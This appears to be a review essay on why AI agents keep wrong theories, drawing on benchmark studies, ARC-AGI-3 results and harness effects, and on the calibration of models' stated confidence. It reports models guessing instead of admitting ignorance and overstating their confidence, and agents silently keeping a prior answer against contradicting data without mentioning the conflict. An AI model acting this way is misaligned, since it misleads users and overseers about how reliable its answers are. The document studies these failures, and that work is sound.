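| saw it and explained it away | keep the evidence in view, then remove whatever makes the old rule attractive | the agent drops the rule only after the second step |

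These changes have to be tested one at a time. The condition in *AdaExploreBench* that kept finished cases visible both supplied evidence and prevented forgetting, so it can't separate their effects.

Another approach is to read the agent's reasoning. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 runs of agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, working on tasks such as identifying the ions in a chemical sample. A language model labelled each step in the reasoning traces with categories such as hypothesis, test and evidence. In 53% of the traces, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it, and in 68% it gathered a result but didn't use it. The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26% of the traces.

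These figures suggest that neglecting evidence is at least as common as not seeking it, but they don't show how often an agent should have revised its idea, since the first one may have been correct. Agents left results unused most often in routine computing tasks that hardly call for hypotheses (82% of traces, compared with 60% in tasks that do).

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) took 18 questions about single-cell measurements, such as which gene marks a cell type or how the mix of cell types shifts, and edited the agents' data files to support a different answer. Agents built on three Claude models, the newest being Opus 5.5, gave the new answer in 61% of runs and the original one in 30%. Agents built on two GPT-5.6 models did about as well.

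Keeping the original answer could be justified, since a biologist who sees one dataset contradict a well-established fact may reasonably suspect the dataset. The agent who thinks only one lock in a thousand has changed is in a similar position. But the biologist would normally mention the conflict, and in most runs where agents kept the original answer, they did not. Agents also followed the data only slightly more often, in 67% of runs, when the edited version was biologically unremarkable.

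Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, and the share of runs that followed the edited data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents had already been able to analyse the data, so the familiar names had probably led them to rely on what they already knew. This is the second step in the table, and it makes a good case that prior knowledge overrode visible evidence. It can't show whether the agents considered the data and rejected them or never noticed the conflict.

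Researchers can look for that moment by questioning the agent during a task. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, did this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In a typical failure, the agent sees a knife on the table and then writes that it still needs to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases from two trained agents. At three points in each case, they asked the agent a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and measured the probabilities of the two answers. Before the action that revealed the fact, the agents favored neither answer. After the action but before its result, they strongly expected the wrong answer. The result weakened this expectation only a little, even though it was in the agent's context.

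When the researchers added a description of the true situation, the agents answered correctly and completed many more of the tasks, so they could act on the right belief once they had it. The description might have worked by repeating the fact more prominently, so we can't tell whether the agents had explained the result away or missed it. The cases were chosen because the agents had neglected something, so they don't show how common the problem is.

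Forgetting is the easiest cause to exclude when a learner keeps a wrong rule, because the experimenter can show it the full history. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, did this with a card-sorting test that psychologists use to measure flexibility. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns after each card whether the match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. A *perseverative response* is one that follows a rule that feedback since the last change has already ruled out. When the models received text descriptions of the cards and the full history, the best ones matched or exceeded the range of 11 human players.

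That result is much better than those in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), where every model was far less accurate than people and kept applying the old rule just as often after longer exposure to the new one. The later result also shows that today's models can readily revise a rule under favourable conditions. The card test has only three or four possible rules, and the player gets a verdict on every card without having to ask. *AdaExploreBench* has many possible rules, and the agent has to decide what to look for.

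In one game from that benchmark, GPT-6-Sol gathered evidence of a rule change but didn't use it. Under the original rule, falling output on a production line required stronger intervention, but after the change, rising output did. GPT-6-Sol tested two cases that differed only in whether output was rising or falling. The second-strongest action did better with rising output than with falling output, and the two weakest did worse, which pointed to the new rule. But the same mild action was best in both cases, so a player that compared only the best actions would have seen no difference. GPT-6-Sol then chose the strongest of the four actions for an order on a line with steeply falling output, where it was the worst choice. At the end, it still described the effect of output according to the old rule, though it had correctly noticed that another fact had become relevant.

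Sometimes an agent has the right belief and acts against it, in which case more evidence won't help. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the open model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small maze. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked the way it had chosen. They also interrupted its reasoning at many points to make it pick a move, and found that its final choice had typically settled about halfway through the trace. Objections written late in a trace may therefore come after the decision, though the decision isn't necessarily premature, because the model had access to the whole maze from the start.

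### Beliefs that a counterexample can remove

If agents overlook contradictions, the software around the model can check for them. In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), this software stores each belief as a claim that an experiment could refute, stating that a certain action has a certain observable result under a certain condition. When an action's result differs from the model's prediction, the system forms one or more such claims to explain the result. It may then run an experiment to decide between them.

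The agent can't use a new claim to plan right away. In most of the tests, the claim first had to hold for at least two different objects in two different episodes. The surprise that suggested the claim doesn't count as evidence for it, since the claim was made to fit that surprise. If counterexamples appear later, the rule can be narrowed to the cases it still fits, suspended or retired.

One test used a grid world where the agent has to open a locked door and pick up a box in the next room. After 20 of 40 episodes, a different key opens the door, and the agent isn't told. Two harder versions add conditions that a model wouldn't expect, such as being able to lift the box only when the door is shut. All the systems in the table used Claude Haiku 4.5. The second system doesn't use learned rules, and WorldEvolver is an earlier system that remembers past events and facts. Each cell gives the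 success rate before and after the key changes.

| Version | EvoBelief | No learned rules | WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| box lifts only with the door shut | 62% → 95% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| door needs a second, empty-handed push | 78% → 82% | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% |
| easier control | 83% → 78% | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% |

The comparison between systems mostly shows that EvoBelief can learn unusual rules, since the others were already failing the harder versions before the switch. The evidence that it can also revise rules comes from its own results. When the old key stopped working, EvoBelief dropped its rule about the door, experimented again and found a replacement, and its success rate recovered. Without its own experiments, it did no better than the version without learned rules.

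Stored beliefs also helped when the environment did not change. In ALFWorld, EvoBelief's learned rules raised the success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. The gain with Haiku 4.5 shrank to 11 percentage points when the systems with and without learned rules could both look up what had happened in earlier episodes.

The researchers had to write separate software for each environment to turn observations into testable claims, which would be harder in an environment nobody has studied. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also note that chance effects would require statistical tests instead of simple counts. With the locked chest, for example, a good key fails one time in five, so a system that treated each failure as a counterexample would soon lower its confidence in a true rule.

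## Wrong theories in the ARC-AGI-3 games

The ARC-AGI-3 games combine skills that the earlier experiments tested separately. A player must think of a rule, test it, give it up if it fails, and also discover what counts as winning. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026. The best model then scored 0.5%, and by September another had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize published a detailed analysis of some early failures, and the later scores help show what caused them.

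### Games with no instructions

ARC Prize's in-house studio made 135 games by hand. It published 25 of them, keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last action. The grid changes only when the player acts. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win.

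The designers tried to make knowledge of other games useless. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the boards contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The studio also checked that its games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine several mechanics, so a theory that works on the first level can still be wrong about the game as a whole.

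ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 participants, who had never seen the games before and had one attempt at each game they played. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

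This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person can't solve all of them. On the 25 public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model completes it in *a* actions, then

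level score = (*h* / *a*)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. The baseline is the median among first-time players who completed the level. Thinking doesn't count as an action, and neither does using a tool that leaves the game unchanged. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a baseline of 10 actions, where a model that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 100 earns 1%.

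A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. Levels the model doesn't complete score zero. The overall score is the average of all the game scores.

Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions and got no further. It scored 2.04% for the game. The game has seven levels whose weights add up to 28, and the first level has a weight of 1, so the model scored about 57% on that level. A level's score is (baseline actions ÷ actions taken)², which implies a baseline of about 28 actions.

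Opus won that level with a false theory of what a click does. In another game, ar25, it had understood the first level's main rule by its fourth action. Its score of 0.15% for that eight-level game implies that it scored only about 5% on the first level, because it took more than four times as many actions as the median player. Opus thus scored roughly ten times as much with the false theory as with the true one. A level score measures how quickly a player won, so it is only indirect evidence of what the player believed.

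To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The model gets a zero whether or not it would eventually have abandoned its false theory, which also makes low scores hard to interpret.

### Right about the buttons, wrong about the game

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

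The most common failure was learning what an action does but misunderstanding the game as a whole. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture in the top left corner. Opus had identified by its fourth action that one button rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint. It never worked out how to combine these actions to copy the target, and it scored zero.

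In cn04, Opus had discovered by its 23rd action that it could rotate a shape and then place it. But it wrongly assumed that whole shapes had to overlap, and by its 60th action it was treating something in the top row of the board as a sign of progress. It scored zero on this game too.

The game cn04 is the clearer example of a confident error, because Opus kept acting on a false rule about the goal. In cd82, Opus failed to find the right rule, and ARC Prize doesn't say what Opus believed instead.

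Opus completed no level in either game, so it never got feedback about the goal, but every action gave it some feedback about the buttons. That may explain why it understood the buttons and not the goal.

### An unfamiliar game mistaken for a known one

Both models often explained a new game by comparing it to an old one, such as Tetris, Pong or Sokoban. In ls20, the player has to change a key until it matches the goal. GPT-5.5 treated the game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and scored zero. It compared cd82, the game with the bucket, to falling sand and to Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour.

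Comparisons like these are a form of inductive bias that would often help in ordinary games. The ARC-AGI-3 designers avoided resemblances to existing games, so a familiar look is usually misleading here.

ARC Prize says that the comparisons came to determine the models' actions, and that the models wasted moves testing things the familiar game would allow. That is plausible, but a model might also mention Breakout because it is already lost and has no better idea. Researchers could test this by redrawing the board so that it no longer looks like Breakout while keeping the rules the same, much as Zhang and Li replaced gene names with codes.

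### A level won for the wrong reason

The ka59 run is the clearest example of a success that strengthened a false theory. The first level has two characters and two targets. Opus won it despite wrongly thinking that clicking teleported the character it was controlling. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus's theory turned into "click each target to fill it", and Opus never recovered.

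The win gave Opus no reason to prefer its theory to the true one, since both theories fit the win. The win was like the losing player's four yeses in Wason's game. A careful player would have noted that the first level could be won in more than one way and tried a click that would have different results under the two theories.

Some people get stuck at the same point. Of the ten who tried ka59, three completed the game, two completed five or six levels, two completed only the first level, and three completed none. ARC Prize doesn't report what the players believed, so we can't tell whether a false theory also stopped the ones who got stuck.

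In the first level of ar25, Opus correctly saw that movements were mirrored. In the second level it discovered, at its 227th action, the new rule it needed, which was that the axis of the mirror could move. It then turned to false rules about punching holes and needing a flip. ARC Prize groups this run with ka59, as a partial win that supported a wrong strategy. But Opus's theory in the first level was right, and it seems to have failed in the second because it didn't keep to the true rules it had found.

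### Settling too early and never settling

ARC Prize sums up the difference between the models by saying that Opus 4.7 had the wrong "compression" and GPT-5.5 failed to compress. Compressing here means reducing many observations to one short theory that can guide a plan.

Opus quickly formed a theory and acted on it, whether or not it was true. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and often found the right one, but didn't build a plan on it. In the game ar25, it named the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly identified the two targets and a second character it could switch to, but didn't commit to this reading.

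Only Opus's failure is a confident wrong rule. GPT-5.5 was arguably better calibrated, since it kept several possibilities open when it didn't know the answer, but this hardly helped it. It would have needed to choose one idea provisionally and test it. An agent that only lists hypotheses is no more likely to discover the rule than an agent that is sure of a false one. The overall scores don't show this difference, because both models were within half a percentage point of zero.

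### How far to trust the analysis

For each public game, ARC Prize wrote down a winning strategy. It asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and identify what went wrong. A person looked for patterns across games and models, then checked the findings by hand.

This is a reasonable way to find examples, but ARC Prize calls the first kind of failure dominant without saying how often each kind occurred. We therefore don't know what share of the losses came from false theories rather than from misreading the board or planning badly.

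If a model loses and its trace contains a false statement, that statement will also look like the cause to anyone who knows the solution, even if it wasn't. Checking this would require counting how often the same false beliefs appear in runs that succeed. They sometimes do, as the first level of ka59 shows.

The contrast between the models has another weakness. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize ran it in an "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe how it understood the game and what it might try next. This may well have led it to produce more interpretations. GPT-5.5's official score came from the ordinary test, so the runs ARC Prize scored took place under different conditions from the ones it read.

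### Was the harness to blame?

In July, OpenAI gave a different explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers read the attempts of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. They too found that the model seemed confused, but they traced much of the confusion to the harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and its short notes on them, but not the plans or insights behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That limit fits only about 42 boards of 4,096 cells, even at one character per cell.

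OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and replacing deletion with *compaction*, which means summarising the older part of a conversation. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the leaderboard.

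Restoring GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier observations and reasoning nearly tripled its score, so forgetting was a large part of its problem. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it isn't clear whether the old observations or the old reasoning helped more.

This also casts doubt on the contrast that ARC Prize drew in May. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again each time, so it could easily switch its theory from Tetris to Frogger to Pong, as GPT-5.5 did. Forgetting might even make a model overconfident. If a model notes that a click teleports the character, and the harness deletes the doubts that went with the note, the model will later read its guess as fact. A model that discovers a rule at its 227th action may also lose the evidence for it some forty boards later. Nobody has tested whether either happened to Opus 4.7.

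But memory was only part of the explanation. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Better memory can also preserve a false theory as easily as a true one, and the higher score shows only that the benefits outweighed this harm.

### The case for a minimal harness

ARC Prize used a plain harness because it wants to measure how well a model copes with something new, and a harness can contain much of its designers' own understanding of the games. People solve the games without special preparation, so ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent machine should be able to as well. Giving every model the same interface also makes the models easier to compare.

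Before the launch, ARC Prize invited researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, a game the harness's designers had not seen. On bp35, another unseen game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that gains from specially built harnesses don't carry over reliably to new games.

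The same result also supports OpenAI's position. The model that scored 97.1% on tr87 had previously scored zero, so at least on that game, the zero didn't reflect the limit of what it could work out.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his reply, rejected any harness that someone has built for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that models might then run under unequal conditions, but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

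That is a sensible line to draw for comparing products, because reasoning memory and summaries are ordinary features of the systems people use, and neither gives a model information about the games. The case for keeping them is even stronger when studying wrong theories, because a test that deletes the evidence can't show whether a model would have ignored it.

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the *standard harness*, the model selects which notes to carry forward. In the *provider adapter*, the model uses its maker's features for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations.

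### The scores from March to December

The table shows how quickly the scores rose. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
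| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

OpenAI's 38.3% score for GPT-5.6 Sol is missing because it comes from the public games, while official scores come from the semi-private ones. News reports compare it with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different sets of games and different harnesses. It isn't clear which set is harder, since *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

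Claude Opus 5's result matters because it came before the change in reporting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model also completed five public games that no model had beaten. The Decoder mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. Some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have come from the interface.

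A similar problem affects the best-known comparison, between 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's score used the provider adapter and Sol's used the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, a large increase that the adapter can't explain.

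### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
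| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance. The gap between the columns is far too large to explain that way. Astra scored much higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

These results settle much of the argument about causes, at least for this model. Astra completed nearly every game with the adapter, so it could work out their rules. When it lost the same games in the standard harness, it was probably because it failed to preserve something it needed. If Astra strongly tended to adopt false theories in all circumstances, it would have failed with the adapter too.

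At the no-effort setting, there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to keep, so most of the 61-point gain there probably comes from a better record of the game itself. In the standard harness, more thinking generally helped, perhaps because the model could work out again what it hadn't written down, or because it wrote better notes.

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In the game s5i5, one read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Other notes recorded where each control was and what it did. A plan with exact lengths tests the rule behind it, because the plan will visibly fail if the rule is false. ARC Prize had seen similar but less exact notes from other models, and it didn't test how much the notes helped.

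With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. These counts include exploratory actions. Pursuing a false theory for long would make it very hard to finish so quickly, so Astra must usually have avoided such theories or dropped them early. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won.

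ARC Prize's account of Astra mostly describes successful play and doesn't repeat the May analysis. It doesn't report how many false theories Astra considered or why it abandoned them. Astra's theories worked on every level it completed, but some could still be false in situations the games never produce, just as "red cards only" can work for an entire game of Eleusis.

### Agents that have to check their theories

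Other teams tried to prevent wrong theories by building harnesses that make a model check its ideas. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several with nearly perfect reported scores on the public games. Retrodict, by Ryan Brown, records every board and requires a proposed rule to reproduce that record before the agent may take more actions based on it. It scored 99.9% for $654. Tycho, by Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, can write its theory as a working program and try to prove it wrong. It scored 100%.

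Checking a theory against the record of past moves can't distinguish between two theories that both fit that record. In ka59, such a check would have shown Opus 4.7 that its teleporting theory was wrong only if a recorded click had already contradicted it, and ARC Prize doesn't say whether one had.

These scores are weak evidence that checking is what improves performance. The teams reported their own scores, on games that anyone can study in advance. ARC Prize scored 95.3% on the same games with a harness built to demonstrate how much human knowledge a harness can include. The agents also use different underlying models. Polyphony, an agent that builds verified rules for each game, scored only 19.8%.

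The competition provides a better test, because its final ranking uses games that the teams can't see. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry based on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests its hypotheses about a game in short batches of actions. It records confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files, which remain when older parts of the conversation disappear. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won on the private games with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

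So an agent can do well without a leading company's model or its memory features. Written lists of confirmed and rejected ideas address both causes of failure, because they make the agent test its theories and keep it from forgetting the results. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many choices, including further training and a faster way of running the model, and doesn't measure how much the lists alone contributed.

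The foundation's prize for the best paper also went to research on memory. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues, who had built the Duke harness, won with a method that lets the model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

### What these games leave out

The rise from under 1% to 100% in nine months shows that acting on wrong theories in unfamiliar games was not a permanent limit of language models. Better models and better memory each made a large difference on their own. In May, ARC Prize accurately described how two models failed at the time, under a harness that probably made them play worse. Those failures shouldn't be used to predict how a model from late 2026 will play.

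But false theories are unusually easy to refute in these games. The games are deterministic, so a single failed prediction is enough, unlike a single failure with the unreliable key to the locked chest. The rules also don't change without notice, whereas those in *AdaExploreBench* do.

Each game also has a definite goal that at least two people out of about ten have worked out, so an agent can rely on the answer being neither very strange nor very complicated. The agent knows it has succeeded when it completes a level, and if it did so for the wrong reason, the next level will often reveal the mistake, as the second level of ka59 did. An agent reorganising a company's files may get no such further test, so the result can look right while a false assumption remains in place for months.

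Mistakes do little harm in the games because the player can restart a level and in many cases undo a move, so it is nearly always worth testing a theory by trying something that might fail. An agent using software that sends payments or deletes records may have good reason not to run the experiment that would refute its theory, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how it would act in that situation.

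ARC Prize accepts much of this. It describes the games as tightly bounded, with closed goals and deterministic rules, and it doesn't claim that Astra's result proves general intelligence. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and the benchmark will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

The score also doesn't measure confidence. Two agents that make the same moves get the same score, even if one is certain of its theory and the other thinks the same theory is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. This difference affects the game only if the theory is false, because the less certain agent is then much more likely to notice. If a person asked both agents how sure they were, only the less certain agent's answer would be a useful warning that the theory might be wrong.

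## Why stated confidence exceeds accuracy

The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence in a rule is to ask the model, but the answer is useful only if the model is usually right when it states high confidence. Researchers mostly find that models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy. The gap varies with the model, its training and how hard the questions are.

### Two measures of calibration

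A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Suppose a model makes 20 claims about hidden rules. It is 90% confident in ten of them, of which six are true, and 60% confident in the other ten, of which five are true.

*Expected calibration error* groups the claims by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

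ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of claims in a group and *N* is the total. The two groups are equal in size and have gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, so the error is 0.20.

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another. If eight of the 60% claims had been true, the model's average confidence of 75% would have been close to its accuracy of 70%, but its calibration error would have risen to 0.25.

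The *Brier score* is the average of (*q* − *a*)² over all claims, where *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. A true claim stated at 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a false one scores 0.81. The 20 claims average 0.295, so this model would have done better by saying 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

If a claim has a probability *p* of being true, stating *q* gives an expected Brier score of

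*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the claim is. The second part is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the best policy is to state one's real confidence. A measure with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can have no calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. One always reports 60% confidence. The other reports 90% for half of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the rest, of which 15 are right. Both have no calibration error, but only the second model's confidence helps identify the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

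| | Always says 60% | Says 90% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first model's 0.50 is chance level. Someone with time to check 50 answers would expect to find 20 of the first model's 40 errors, but could find 35 of the second model's errors by checking the answers it gave with 30% confidence.

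A low calibration error is weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful, particularly if the model gives nearly the same number every time. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, while AUROC measures only that ability.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* blames part of the problem on how developers test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published a revised version of the argument. It goes roughly like this:

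1. Most influential tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
2. A model that doesn't know an answer can usually produce one that has some chance *p* of being right.
3. Guessing therefore earns *p* points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.
4. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores on these tests.
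5. Developers therefore tend to end up with models that guess.

The first three steps are solid. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. The third step is simple arithmetic. The fourth is plausible, but the paper supports it with general knowledge of how companies develop models and doesn't measure how strong the pressure is.

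Kalai and colleagues also gave four models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, and scored the answers with and without a penalty for errors. The shares of wrong and missing answers in this table follow from those scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 |
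| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last if only right answers count, but second if a point is deducted for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see its willingness to say "I don't know" as a weakness.

Right-or-wrong grading explains why models answer when they are unsure, but not why they overstate their confidence. A guess gets the same score whether the model says it is 10% sure or certain, so the grading doesn't reward stating confidence accurately. Something else must raise the stated confidence, such as training text full of confident answers or users who prefer an assured tone.

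### Making "I don't know" pay

The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right should answer when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, that is, when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

A penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) gives a threshold of *t*, because 1 + *L* = 1/(1 − *t*) and so *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9.

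Exams for people have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring, so that a model can guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. When they stated a threshold of 50% in the question, all four models scored higher than when the same penalty applied but was not stated. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

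But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. A model that answered only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right would score below zero at that threshold only by bad luck. The models had been told the stakes and still overestimated their chances. For a penalty to make a model hold back at the right times, the model also needs a good estimate of its chance of being right.

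The remedy faces other objections. The researchers acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold, so a model that behaves well when it knows the scoring may not do so in ordinary conversation. The right threshold also depends on how much harm an error would do, which is different for a trivia question and an elevator's load limit. Finally, scoring each reply as right, wrong or no answer leaves out useful replies such as "probably 1912, but check".

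In a puzzle with a hidden rule, the player has a fourth option, which is to run another test. The formula compares answering with giving up, but a player who can still test its hypothesis should compare answering now with answering later, which can change the threshold.

### How often models guess when they don't know

Recent models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly.

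| Reported in 2026 | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The November figure is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others are from the firm's October report on Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

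A rate of 59% means that the model gave false answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 59% of all its answers were false. If a model with this rate got 60 of 100 questions right, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, so about 29% of its 84 answers would be false. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on the test.

By the same measure, the SimpleQA results above give about 97% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The questions differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the newer ones. Still, the drop from Gemini 3 Pro to the Gemini 4 models is large enough that it probably reflects a real change.

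These figures partly support the grading argument, since some leading models still guess on half or more of the questions they can't answer. They also count against a strong version of it, because guessing rates range from 4% to 59% among models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete on many of the same tests. Developers evidently have a lot of freedom in how they respond to the incentive to guess.

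The rate doesn't measure confidence directly. A model could keep it low by refusing many questions it would have answered correctly, and a model with a high rate might attach a warning to every guess.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Before a developer turns a language model into an assistant, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This training tends to produce good calibration because its penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, is a proper scoring rule. If the model gives 80% to continuations that occur only 60% of the time, lowering that figure toward 60% reduces the average penalty.

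Later training can undo a model's calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave to the options A to D were close to its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but much further off afterwards. GPT-4 is an old model, and these results concern the probabilities it gave to answers, not confidence it stated as a number.

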